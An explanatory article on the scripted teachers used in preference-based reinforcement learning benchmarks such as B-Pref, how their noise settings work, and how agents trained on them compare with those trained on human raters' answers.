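# Scripted irrational teachers in preference-based reinforcement learning benchmarks, compared with how human raters behave

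## Why do benchmarks use scripted teachers instead of people?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A programmer writes the reward function in advance, such as one point for every metre a simulated robot moves forward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer could write a rough approximation, but the agent will often find a way to score well on it without doing what anyone wanted. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person, called the rater, instead watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one, and the system works out a reward function from many such choices.

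Benchmarks for comparing learning methods usually replace the human rater with a scripted teacher, a short program that looks up how much reward each clip earned and answers accordingly. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) published a set of these teachers in *B-Pref*, along with two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, and researchers still reuse that set in 2026.

### The training loop

Whether the teacher is a rater or a script, training goes round the same loop:

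1. The agent acts in its environment, and the software records what it does.
2. The software cuts segments out of the recording and pairs them up. A segment is a short run of states and actions, and two segments form a query. Segments in B-Pref last 50 time steps for walking and 25 for the robot arm; Christiano and colleagues showed their raters videos of one to two seconds.
3. The teacher answers that the first segment is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that it cannot compare them. The software throws away queries with the last answer.
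4. A neural network, the reward model, adjusts its estimate of the reward at each step until its predictions fit the answers so far.
5. The agent trains to maximise the estimated reward, which changes its behaviour, and the loop starts again.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all their queries at the start of training instead of throughout it, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the volley went on forever.

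Step 4 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Add up the estimated rewards within each segment to get its partial return, and write R₁ and R₂ for the two sums. Then

P(first segment preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Chess ratings work on the same principle: the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

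Suppose the reward model estimates a partial return of 3 for the first segment and 2 for the second. The formula then gives a 73% chance that the teacher prefers the first. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the teacher's actual answer. If the teacher picks the first segment, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the teacher picks the second, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. A tie counts as half of each answer, so its loss is about 0.81. Training adjusts the network's estimates to lower the total loss over all the stored answers.

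The probability depends only on the gap between the sums. Partial returns of 103 and 102 give the same 73%, so the answers don't determine the overall level of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescale it before the agent trains on it. The formula also implies that errors are very rare when the gap is large. At a gap of 10, a teacher following it picks the worse segment about once in 22,000 queries. People sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer, so Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model on the assumption that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which made a guess about how raters err part of the method from early on.

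### Speed, cost and the missing score

Scripted teachers save the time and expense of human raters, although the expense is modest for a single training run. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who took three to five seconds to answer an average query and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each run. They estimated that 5,000 answers cost roughly $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

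The trouble is that nobody can compare two methods on a single run. Results vary by luck, so Lee and colleagues repeat each experiment ten times, with budgets of up to 2,000 queries for walking and 20,000 for the robot arm. At four seconds an answer, ten runs of 20,000 queries would take more than 220 hours of rating, and that buys one method on one task. Nor can the experimenter simply recycle the answers for the next method. A different method produces different behaviour, and so different segments and new queries. (Researchers can reuse answers when the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with human labels that Kim and colleagues published in 2023.)

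Early papers show how relying on human raters limits experiments. Christiano and colleagues averaged three to five runs for their scripted results but managed only one per task with raters, and one robot's progress was irregular because a contractor strayed from the labelling schedule. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested several training setups on nine video games, with up to 6,800 answers per run. They used scripted answers for most of the experiments and human raters for only one setup. They also estimate that a rater's preferences supply only a few hundred bits of information an hour. Scripts also make experiments easier to repeat. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) cites scalability and reproducibility as its reasons for generating preferences automatically.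 Its largest dataset compares every possible pair of 324 recordings, for a total of 52,326 comparisons.

A large enough budget would fix all of that, but it would not fix the second problem, which is that nobody can observe a rater's true reward function. Lee and colleagues give this as the main obstacle to a standard benchmark with human feedback. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 queries in under an hour, and the evidence that it worked is a video of the robot doing backflips. The video is convincing, but it provides no score for comparing their method with a rival that produced a slightly different backflip.

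The designers of a benchmark task write a reward function for it, called the ground-truth reward. The learner has no access to this reward, but the scripted teacher uses it to choose answers, and the experimenters use it to score the agent. For their walking tasks, Lee and colleagues report the score as a normalized return, which is the return of the agent trained on preferences divided by the return of an agent trained directly on the ground-truth reward. For example, if these returns are 800 and 1,000, the normalized return is 0.8.

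A known reward does not by itself require a scripted teacher, since people can also answer queries on those tasks, as they did for Christiano and colleagues. But the score then measures how well the raters' answers conveyed the programmer's reward function, which may not be what the raters cared about. For instance, the standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalize large torques. Raters cannot see torque in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty before they started. A scripted teacher avoids this mismatch because its answers and the score come from the same function.

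### The oracle teacher, and what "irrational" means

The simplest scripted teacher is the oracle teacher, which always prefers the segment with the higher total reward. If one segment earned 41 and the other 40, it picks the first every time, however similar the two would look to a person. Other teachers can be less consistent. A teacher based on the Bradley–Terry model multiplies both total rewards by a number β, the rationality constant, before converting them into a probability of preferring each segment. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random. When the total rewards differ by 1, it prefers the better segment 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. As β goes to infinity, it becomes the oracle teacher.

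Both early Atari papers used an oracle to stand in for people. Lee and colleagues thought this unrealistic and gave their other scripted teachers faults: noise, short-sightedness, random mistakes, ties and skipped queries. They call these "irrationalities", a term that here covers any departure from the oracle teacher. A rater who declares a tie between two nearly identical clips is irrational in this sense, though most people would call that sensible. So is a rater who answers carefully but prefers graceful movement when the reward function counts only speed.

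Scripted teachers are still standard. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's scripted faults to a setting where the teacher approves or rejects one segment at a time. *LEMUR* (2026) supplements its scripted experiments with a small human check, in which the researchers themselves acted as teachers and each answered 200 queries in under half an hour. They acknowledge that because they know the method so well, their answers can show that it works with human feedback but not how ordinary raters behave.

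### Measuring raters without knowing what they want

Researchers can check a scripted teacher against real people even when the raters' reward functions are hidden, because they can measure whether raters are consistent without knowing those functions. There are four common designs for measuring this.

Test–retest agreement is the share of matching answers when the same rater answers the same queries again later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbot replies, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their old answers hidden. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases (68%).

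The time between ratings matters because a rater who remembers the first answer can repeat it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched the computational linguistics literature and found only 56 papers that reported this kind of measurement. Most of those whose timing could be determined repeated the items within the same session. Two of the 56 studied the delay itself, and in both, consistency fell as the delay grew. High consistency after a ten-minute gap may therefore be due in good part to memory.

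One way to test for an order effect is to show a rater segment A on the left and B on the right, and later the reverse. A rater who picks the left-hand clip both times has preferred A once and B once. This could happen once by accident, but if the rater picks left both times clearly more often than right both times over many queries, that is an order effect. Ordinary training data will hardly ever reveal one, so researchers have to set up the test deliberately. Lee and colleagues judge it very unlikely that their software would draw the same two segments again in the opposite order.

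Inter-annotator agreement is the share of matching answers when different people get the same queries. Comparing it with test–retest agreement helps to separate differences of opinion from raters' own inconsistency. Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 people label short texts, for offensiveness among other things, and then label them again two weeks later. People matched their own earlier label 74% of the time and another person's label 67% of the time. Both figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary material, because the study used texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Still, people disagreed with each other on these texts only 7 percentage points more often than they disagreed with themselves.

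Raw percentages overstate how well raters agree, because two people flipping coins would match half the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible gain over chance. If raters agree on 75% of queries and use both answers equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

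Kappa's correction for chance can be large when one answer dominates. Suppose raters choose "first" 90% of the time. Two people answering at random in those proportions would match on 82% of queries, so 85% observed agreement yields a kappa of only about 0.17. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, lists two of the measure's limitations as this sensitivity to lopsided answers and the requirement that every item receive the same number of ratings. James also warns that agreement shows only consistency. For example, five raters will agree perfectly if they all mistake a stumbling robot for a fast one.

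To look for fatigue or drift, researchers compare a rater's answers from the start of a session with those from the end. Logs from a normal training run are poorly suited to this because early queries show an agent that can barely stand and late ones show an agent that has learned to walk. A change in the answers could come from the rater or from the clips, so researchers need to shuffle the queries first for a clean test.

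### Clips and text

Evidence about raters comes from work in which they compare clips of simulated robots or video games, and from work in which they compare or score text, most of it now from language models. These tasks are less alike than their shared vocabulary suggests.

Christiano and colleagues gave their clip raters fairly strict instructions. Raters were told to "select the one in which better things happen", and each robot had a rule for what "better" meant. For the one-legged Hopper, rightward movement mattered most, and height decided near-ties. Each answer took a few seconds, and a rater might give several thousand. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared two replies to a question from their own chat history and marked on a five-point scale which they would rather receive. The researchers picked 15 pairs for each person and deliberately did not tell participants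 what to value.

A "mistake" is easier to define when raters compare clips than when they compare text. With clips, the rater has a stated goal and the task has a ground-truth reward, so an answer can be wrong by either standard. When someone says which of two replies to their own question they prefer, it is hard to see what would make the answer wrong, other than pressing the wrong button. Short-sightedness also means something different for clips and text. A clip lasts a second or two, and a rater may give too much weight to how it ends, whereas a reader can go back to the first paragraph. A rater of text may have to judge whether a claim is true, while the difficulty with a clip is often just working out what is happening. Christiano and colleagues suspected that hard-to-follow clips were why their agent did badly at the game Q\*bert with human feedback.

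For these reasons, a bias found when people judge text is only a hypothesis about how they judge clips. People who tire of reading long answers might not tire of judging two-second clips of robots, or they might get bored sooner. Only an experiment with clips can show which.

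## How does B-Pref build its irrational teachers?

B-Pref's six scripted teachers are all the same short program, SimTeacher, run with different settings of five parameters: a skip threshold, a tie threshold, the rationality constant β, a discount factor γ and a mistake probability ε.

### The program, step by step

In the version that Lee and colleagues print, the program works in a fixed order:

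1. Add up the rewards in each segment. If even the better segment's partial return is below the skip threshold, discard the query and stop.
2. If the two partial returns differ by less than the tie threshold, answer that the segments are equally good and stop.
3. Otherwise, draw a preference at random, with odds that depend on the rewards, β and γ.
4. With probability ε, reverse that preference.

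The odds in step 3 come from the Bradley–Terry model with β and γ added. For a segment of H steps, where r(t) is the reward at step t, the program computes a discounted sum:

D = γ^(H−1)·r(1) + … + γ²·r(H−2) + γ·r(H−1) + r(H)

Then, writing D₁ and D₂ for the two segments,

P(first segment preferred) = exp(βD₁) / (exp(βD₁) + exp(βD₂))

When γ is 1, every step counts equally and D is the partial return. When γ is smaller, the last step still counts in full, but steps count less the earlier they come. Ordinary discounting in reinforcement learning does the opposite and gives less weight to later rewards. Lee and colleagues call their version "myopic", though the rater they describe is more forgetful than short-sighted and mostly remembers how the clip ended.

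Myopia enters only at step 3, because the skip and tie tests use undiscounted sums. For example, a robot might earn 1 point for each step it spends walking and nothing for lying on the ground. In one segment it walks for 25 steps and then lies down for 25, and in the other it does the reverse. Both undiscounted sums are 25, so a teacher with γ = 0.9 and any tie threshold above zero labels the pair a tie, although its discounted sums are 0.67 and 9.28. With the tie test switched off and β = 1, the same teacher picks the second segment more than 99.9% of the time. A real rater who had forgotten the start of both clips would presumably also have forgotten it when deciding whether they were equally good.

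Step 4 only reverses preferences, so the program never declares a tie by accident or accidentally picks a winner between segments that pass the tie test. Because the skip test comes first, the program discards two equally terrible segments instead of calling them a tie.

Setting a threshold to zero also has some odd effects. A tie requires a difference smaller than the threshold, so at zero the teacher never declares one, even when the two totals are identical. Lee and colleagues' printed rule for the oracle then selects the second segment. This hardly matters when rewards vary continuously from step to step, but it could matter a lot on other tasks. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, warn against equal-length segments when the reward is a constant penalty per step. Every segment then has the same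 total, so a scripted teacher has no basis for choosing between them. Taken literally, SimTeacher would make even the oracle discard every query on such a task, because all the totals would be negative and therefore below a skip threshold of zero.

### The six settings

The oracle has infinite β, γ = 1, ε = 0 and both thresholds at zero. Each of the other teachers changes one of those settings:

| Teacher | Setting changed | What the teacher does |
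|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | Picks the higher partial return every time |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Often errs on close queries, rarely on lopsided ones |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten on average, however clear the query |
| Skip | skip threshold above zero | Discards queries in which both segments earn little |
| Equal | tie threshold above zero | Calls a tie when the totals are close |
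| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of each segment |

The appendix to B-Pref lists ε = 0 for the Mistake teacher, which would make it identical to the oracle. This must be a misprint, since the main text gives 0.1, and Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) also interpret the experiment in *RIME* as corrupting 10% of the answers.

Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time to isolate its effect. They acknowledge that perhaps none of the faults alone matches real human behaviour, and they note that anyone can combine several in the same program. Their experiments include no combinations and test each fault at only one strength.

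Combining faults is complicated because the settings interact. Suppose one segment earns 0.1 more than the other at each of 50 steps. With β = 1 and γ = 1, the gap between their sums is 5, and the teacher picks the better segment 99% of the time. Lowering γ to 0.9 reduces the gap to about 1, and the teacher is right only 73% of the time. Forgetting the beginning shouldn't change the answer, since the better segment was better throughout. But discounting shrinks both sums, and at a fixed β, smaller sums make the choices noisier. To make the teacher forgetful without adding noise, an experimenter would have to raise β.

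Stoc and Mistake both produce wrong answers, but on different queries. When the partial returns differ by 3, Stoc errs about 5% of the time, and when they differ by 10, almost never. Mistake errs 10% of the time in both cases. (Whether human errors look like either pattern, or depend on what the clips look like, is a question for the evidence from raters.)

### How short is the memory of the Myopic teacher?

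A γ of 0.9 drastically reduces the weight of early steps in a 50-step segment. The weights form a geometric series, so the last 10 steps have a combined weight of (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/0.1, or about 6.5, out of a total of (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)/0.1, or about 9.9. The last 10 steps therefore carry about 65% of the weight, while the first half of the segment carries less than 7%. The first step counts about 1/175 as much as the last. In the 25-step segments that B-Pref uses with the robot arm, the last 10 steps carry about 70% of the weight.

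Suppose a robot walks well for 40 steps and then stumbles for 10 in the first segment, and stumbles for 40 steps and then walks well for 10 in the second. At 1 point per good step, the partial returns are 40 and 10, so the oracle picks the first segment. Myopic picks the second because the discounted sums are 3.4 and 6.5.

But if the robot walks steadily in one segment and slowly in the other, the last 10 steps of each segment look much like the rest, and Myopic gives the same label as the oracle. How often the two teachers' labels differ therefore depends on how much the behaviour's quality changes within a segment.

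### A threshold that moves with the agent

A fixed tie threshold would be awkward because rewards come on different scales in different tasks. A gap of 3 points might be large in one task and trivial in another. Lee and colleagues therefore tie both thresholds to the agent's performance:

threshold = (H/T) · R_avg · 0.1

H is the number of steps in a segment, T is the number in a full episode, and R_avg is the current agent's average return per episode. If H = 50, T = 1,000 and R_avg = 600, the agent earns an average of 600 × 50/1,000 = 30 points per segment, and the threshold is a tenth of that, or 3.

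The Equal teacher marks two segments as tied whenever their total rewards differ by less than 3 points, whether the segments are good or bad. It therefore treats totals of 3.5 and 6 as a tie, although the second is 71% higher, but not totals of 40 and 43.5, which differ by only 9%.

The Skip teacher skips a query only when both segments earn less than 3 points, which is a tenth of the agent's current average. The skipped queries are pairs of failures, such as two clips in which the robot lies on the ground. Some of these failures may date from early in training, because the software draws its queries from everything the agent has done so far.

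Because R_avg changes during training, the same query can get different answers at different times. When the agent averages 60 points an episode, the threshold is 0.3, so Equal prefers a segment worth 12 points to one worth 10, and Skip accepts a pair worth 2 and 1. When the agent averages 600, the threshold is 3, so Equal calls the first pair a tie and Skip discards the second. Human raters may also become more demanding as an agent improves, but Lee and colleagues introduce the moving threshold to handle reward scales and cite no evidence that people behave this way.

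B-Pref makes no similar adjustment for β, although the same problem arises there. At β = 1, a gap of 0.3 points gives a 57% chance of the right answer. Multiplying every reward in the task by 10 raises that chance to 95% without changing which behaviour is best. "Stoc" therefore means a different amount of noise on each task, and a method that copes with Stoc on one task but fails on another may have had a less noisy teacher on the first.

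### What happened when agents learned from these teachers

B-Pref's walking tasks are Walker (two legs) and Quadruped (four legs). Its robot-arm tasks are Button Press and Sweep Into, in which the arm sweeps an object into a hole. The agents received readings such as joint positions instead of images, and rewards at every step instead of only at the end.

Lee and colleagues compared two learning methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is their reimplementation of Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel had published earlier in 2021, keeps all the agent's past experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes. To make the comparison fair, both methods began with exploration without a teacher. Both also selected queries the same way, by training three reward models and choosing the pairs of segments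 on which the models disagreed most.

For each combination, Lee and colleagues report the interquartile mean of ten runs, which averages the middle half of the results so that one unusually good or bad run doesn't decide the comparison. For the robot arm, they report the success rate instead of the normalized return.

PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, and by a wide margin on the robot arm tasks. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc.

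The cross-entropy loss helps explain why a few reversed answers do so much damage. Suppose the reward model correctly rates one segment 10 points above another. The loss is about 0.00005 if the teacher agrees, but about 10 if the teacher's answer is reversed, as much as 200,000 correct answers on similar queries combined. Training then pushes the model strongly toward the wrong answer. With unlimited queries, the correct majority would still outweigh the errors, but at 500 queries, a typical budget for Walker, about 50 answers are wrong and the network is flexible enough to start fitting them individually. Stoc avoids such glaring errors, and the learner uses the same formula that Stoc samples from. Stoc still hurts learning, because many of its answers on close queries are little better than random.

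Cheng and colleagues, who developed a method for filtering out suspect answers, measured the effect of mistakes. PEBBLE scored 749 on Walker, where the maximum is about 1,000, when 10% of answers were wrong. It scored 431 when 30% were wrong, even though they had doubled the number of queries to 1,000. Its success rate on Button Press fell from 93% to 22%, again with twice as many queries.

Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a standard remedy. They trained the reward model with a target probability of 0.95, instead of 1, that the chosen segment is better. The training loss is then lowest at an estimated gap of about 2.9, where the formula gives 95%, so a reversed answer does less damage. On Walker, with the Mistake teacher and 500 queries, the gain was marginal. Smoothing softens every answer equally and doesn't help identify the wrong ones. The 0.95 target also corresponds to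 a 5% error rate, but the teacher's was 10%. Cheng and colleagues found much the same at a 30% error rate. Smoothing changed PEBBLE's score from 431 to 425 on Walker and from 125 to 117 on Quadruped.

### Can ties and skips beat perfect answers?

The most surprising result was on Quadruped, where agents did better with Equal and Skip than with the oracle. Cheng and colleagues later ran PEBBLE with the same kinds of teacher, alongside Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), a method that also takes the agent's performance into account when it updates the reward model. Their averages over five runs are returns for the two walking tasks and success rates for Hammer, in which a robot arm drives a screw into a wall:

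| Task and method | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, PEBBLE | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 |
| Walker, MRN | 914 | 943 | 920 | 882 |
| Quadruped, PEBBLE | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 |
| Quadruped, MRN | 683 | 667 | 653 | 526 |
| Hammer, PEBBLE | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% |
| Hammer, MRN | 67% | 44% | 52% | 42% |

PEBBLE did better with the Equal and Skip teachers than with the oracle on all three tasks. MRN did slightly worse with them on Quadruped and considerably worse on Hammer. The runs also varied widely. PEBBLE's standard deviation with the oracle on Quadruped was 194, larger than its apparent gain from either Equal or Skip. Ties and skips may help some methods on some tasks, but these results don't establish a general advantage.

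Ties might help, though, because the Equal teacher's labels give the reward model some information about the size of the difference between two segments. The oracle gives the same answer whether the segments earned 41 and 40 or 41 and 5. In both cases, the loss keeps falling as the reward model widens the gap between its estimates, so the model learns to exaggerate trivial differences. With a tie, the loss is lowest when the estimates are equal.

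Lee and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing queries on Quadruped and counted how many ties the Equal teacher gave under each. Choosing the queries about which the reward model was least certain produced more ties than choosing at random, but also better agents. They attribute the improvement to uncertain queries being more informative. That may well be true, but the result at least shows that a larger share of ties need not hold the agent back.

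The case for skips is weaker. A skipped query gives the reward model no information, so skipping can only help by removing comparisons that would have misled the model or taken up its capacity. Lee and colleagues describe Skip in their results as skipping "queries with similar behaviors", but their program skips queries with low rewards, even if the two robots fail in very different ways.

The Myopic teacher's results are also mixed. With it, PEBBLE lost over 100 points on Walker and none on Quadruped, while MRN showed roughly the opposite pattern.

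### Are ties and skips irrational at all?

The Equal and Skip teachers mostly aren't irrational in the everyday sense. Lee and colleagues introduce both behaviours as things a teacher "would like" to do, and in discussing their results they group Equal and Skip with the oracle as teachers that give correct labels. Cheng and colleagues also count Skip's labels as correct, but they put Equal with Myopic among the teachers that can give "ambiguous or wrong labels".

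The best argument for calling a skip a fault is that it can withhold useful feedback. An agent that can't yet walk would benefit from learning that standing for a moment is better than falling over immediately, even if a rater finds both clips hopeless. The moving threshold limits this problem because it is very low while the agent still performs badly. A rater who skipped every clip without recognisable walking would do far more harm early in training than the Skip teacher does.

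Repeating a query would fix some teachers' errors but not Myopic's. If Mistake answered the same query 101 times, the majority of its answers would almost certainly agree with the oracle. The same goes for Stoc, unless the two segments are very close in reward. Myopic would give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Of the five faults, only myopia gives the teacher a consistently mistaken view of which behaviour is better. The other four leave the teacher's goal intact and make its answers noisier or fewer. B-Pref therefore mostly tests whether a learning method tolerates random errors and missing information, and only a small part of it tests how the method handles raters who reliably want something other than the ground-truth reward.

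### Where the faults and their settings come from

Lee and colleagues support the claim that people are irrational in many ways by citing *The Oxford Handbook of Cognitive Science* as a whole and a paper by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021). That paper concerns irrational demonstrators, who show an agent what to do instead of comparing its behaviours. Lee and colleagues take the random-choice formula from earlier work on learning from preferences. They justify each individual fault with a sentence or so of common sense: people can be short-sighted, people make accidental errors, and a teacher shown two bad clips would like to discard the query.

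These are all reasonable guesses, but Lee and colleagues did not fit any of the settings to data from raters. They do not explain why they set β to 1, γ to 0.9, ε to 0.1 and the thresholds to a tenth of an average segment's return. The nearest precedent for ε is Christiano and colleagues' assumption that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. But a random answer to a two-way choice is right half the time, so that assumption implies 5% wrong answers, half as many as the Mistake teacher gives.

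The teachers can still show that a learning method fails when 10% of answers are wrong, which is worth knowing whether or not people err at exactly that rate. The settings matter more when someone reads a good score as evidence that a method will work with people. Cheng and colleagues think that doing well with several scripted teachers makes success with real ones more likely, but they list the mismatch between B-Pref's noise and human noise among the limitations of their work and call for simulations closer to real raters.

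### How later papers changed the definitions

Later authors have kept the teachers' names more faithfully than the definitions. Cheng and colleagues stay close to the original but leave out Stoc and raise Mistake's error rate to as much as 30%. They also give their agents more queries at higher error rates, going from 20,000 to 80,000 for Hammer, so comparing results across error rates understates the harm that mistakes would do on a fixed budget.

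Metcalf and colleagues depart further from B-Pref's definition, describing Skip as the oracle with a random 10% of queries discarded. That teacher skips queries regardless of their content, so learning from it is the same as learning from the oracle with 450 answers instead of 500. B-Pref's Skip discards only pairs of failures, so the number discarded depends on how many such pairs turn up. Metcalf and colleagues say they used B-Pref's published code for preference learning, so their experiments may have followed the original rule, with only the description changed.

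Their definition of Equal is mostly the same as B-Pref's. They call a tie when the returns differ by less than 0.5% of the agent's recent average return. With 50-step segments and 1,000-step episodes, B-Pref's formula gives 50/1,000 × 0.1, which is also 0.5%. The two rules differ only when the segments or episodes have other lengths.

Some of the other changes are small. In their account, the oracle and the noisy teacher (their name for Stoc) call a tie when two returns are exactly equal, which removes the odd preference for the second segment. Mistake reverses the answers to 10% of each batch of queries, where B-Pref reverses each answer with a 10% chance. In a batch of 50, their version makes exactly 5 errors, while B-Pref's usually makes between 3 and 7. They also describe the noisy teacher's odds as proportional to the relative returns. Taken literally, this would give the first segment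 a 60% chance when the returns are 3 and 2, while the Bradley–Terry formula gives 73%, but the wording may just be loose.

*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of the field, reproduces B-Pref's formula but explains that the teacher skips a query when "the total segment reward is less than a threshold", without specifying which segment. If one low-reward segment were enough, the teacher would skip many of the easiest and most informative queries, those that pair a failure with a success.

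The score has changed along with the teachers. Lee and colleagues report the normalized return at the end of training. Metcalf and colleagues average it over the whole of training, which rewards fast learning as well as a good final result. An agent that spends the first half of training at 20% of the reference return and the second half at 100% scores 1.0 by the original measure and 0.6 by the later one.

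## Do agents learn differently from people than from scripts?

Lee and colleagues didn't fit B-Pref's settings to data from raters, but scripts can be compared with people more directly by training one agent on people's answers and another on a script's, then comparing the agents. Several research groups have done this, all with clips of simulated robots, drones or video games. Agents trained by people usually score about the same or somewhat lower on the benchmark's own measure. The gap varies a lot between tasks and learning methods, and on a few tasks the agents trained by people score higher.

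### The first comparison

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks using 700 human answers per task, and compared them with agents trained on 350, 700 and 1,400 answers from an oracle. They judged the human answers to be between half as efficient and equally efficient as the oracle's, depending on the task. On most of their seven Atari games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as 5,500 oracle answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 oracle answers.

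They suggest that the shortfall on the games may be due to contractors' errors, inconsistency between contractors, and the uneven pace at which they worked. B-Pref has no setting for pace. A script answers each query immediately, whereas a contractor may take a break and then answer a long batch of queries, all showing what the agent was doing at that stage.

People clearly beat the oracle on two tasks. For the four-legged Ant robot, raters were instructed to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The official reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely receives any reward. Raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their preferences outperformed one trained on the real game score. A programmer could write either hint into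 a script, so I think both wins owe more to weak reward functions than to any special human ability.

The evidence is limited because each human result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the robots.

### Fifty raters for every query

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, which is a different paper from the one that redefined Skip and Equal. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, using three sources of reward for each task: the ground-truth reward, the oracle's answers and a crowd's answers.

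Each agent first explored for 10,000 steps without a teacher. Ten rounds of queries followed, one every 20,000 steps, with the last at step 190,000. The agent then trained for another 310,000 steps with no new answers. In each round, the crowd received 200 queries, of which the reward model used 100, and 50 people answered each query. The 2,033 raters came from 46 countries and gave about 280,000 answers. The raters read a description of the task and could pick either clip, call a tie or say they could not tell, and the most common answer became the label.

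No agent had received feedback before the first round, so the crowd and the oracle judged the same 200 pairs of clips for all three tasks. The first round is therefore the cleanest part of the comparison. From the second round on, they judged different clips because their earlier answers had produced different agents.

The table gives the share of first-round labels on which the crowd and the oracle matched, then normalized returns, with the crowd's agent first and the oracle's second:

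| Task | Matching labels, round one | Return after round one | Average return, steps 0–190,000 | Average return, steps 190,000–500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

After one round, agents trained on the crowd's labels outperformed those trained on the oracle's on all three tasks, even though the crowd disagreed with the oracle on 25% to 42% of the pairs. The oracle never declared a tie, so every tie in the crowd's vote counts as a disagreement. Metcalf and colleagues think those ties are why the crowd's labels worked better.

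This early lead deserves little weight, because the researchers measured it after only 20,000 steps of training on the new reward, when the reference agent had probably learned little too. A score of 1.01 on the run task most likely means neither agent could run yet. Over the first 190,000 steps as a whole, the two teachers' agents performed almost equally well.

The late deficit is more serious, especially on the stand task, where the oracle's agent went from 0.60 to 0.96 while the crowd's stayed at about 0.6. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to people being less able than the oracle to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target. Their explanation fits the walk task, where the crowd matched the oracle less often in the last two rounds, but not the stand task, where the deficit was largest and the crowd matched the oracle slightly more often towards the end.

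Alternatively, the problem may have arisen after the last round of queries. The agent then kept changing for 310,000 steps while its reward model stayed fixed, so any flaw in the reward model had a long time to worsen the agent's behavior. A few more rounds would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Removing contentious labels didn't help much. Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement among raters, the 100 with the least, and 100 chosen at random. On the walk task, these agents scored 0.56, 0.49 and 0.87 respectively. The random pairs also gave the highest score on the stand task, and on the run task they did about as well as the most-agreed pairs. Perhaps the pairs that everyone agrees on are mostly obvious, so the reward model learns little from them.

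### What a majority vote hides

The "human" teacher in this experiment is the majority vote of 50 raters, which is much more reliable than a single rater. If each rater independently picks the better clip 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. Slips and moments of inattention therefore mostly cancel out before the label reaches the reward model.

Voting does not remove mistakes that most raters share. If a stumbling robot looks fast to nearly everyone, the majority of 50 votes will be wrong too. The experiment is therefore a decent test of whether people as a group want what the reward function rewards, at least on pairs where the vote wasn't close. We learn little from it about what happens when one tired contractor answers a thousand queries, which B-Pref's noisy teachers are meant to imitate.

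A few studies keep individual raters separate. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), 16 people took part in sessions of 1 to 1.5 hours. Each session supplied the answers for one training run, so differences between people show up as differences between runs. There were 7 runs on a task with a pendulum and 12 on one with a pole mounted on a cart. *Decomposition and Foresight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 18 people to compare human with simulated teachers, both in how they choose and in how the resulting agents behave. Different people took part in different conditions, and with so few participants, it is hard to separate the effect of a condition from the quirks of the people in it.

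Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected crowd answers on a larger range of tasks (30) and found that agents trained on them were competitive with agents trained on carefully designed rewards. They filtered the answers twice before training, so their data also understates how noisy a crowd is. Their main comparison is with the hand-written reward itself, so it doesn't show how well agents would have done with a scripted teacher and the same number of queries.

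### Three reward models, two kinds of teacher

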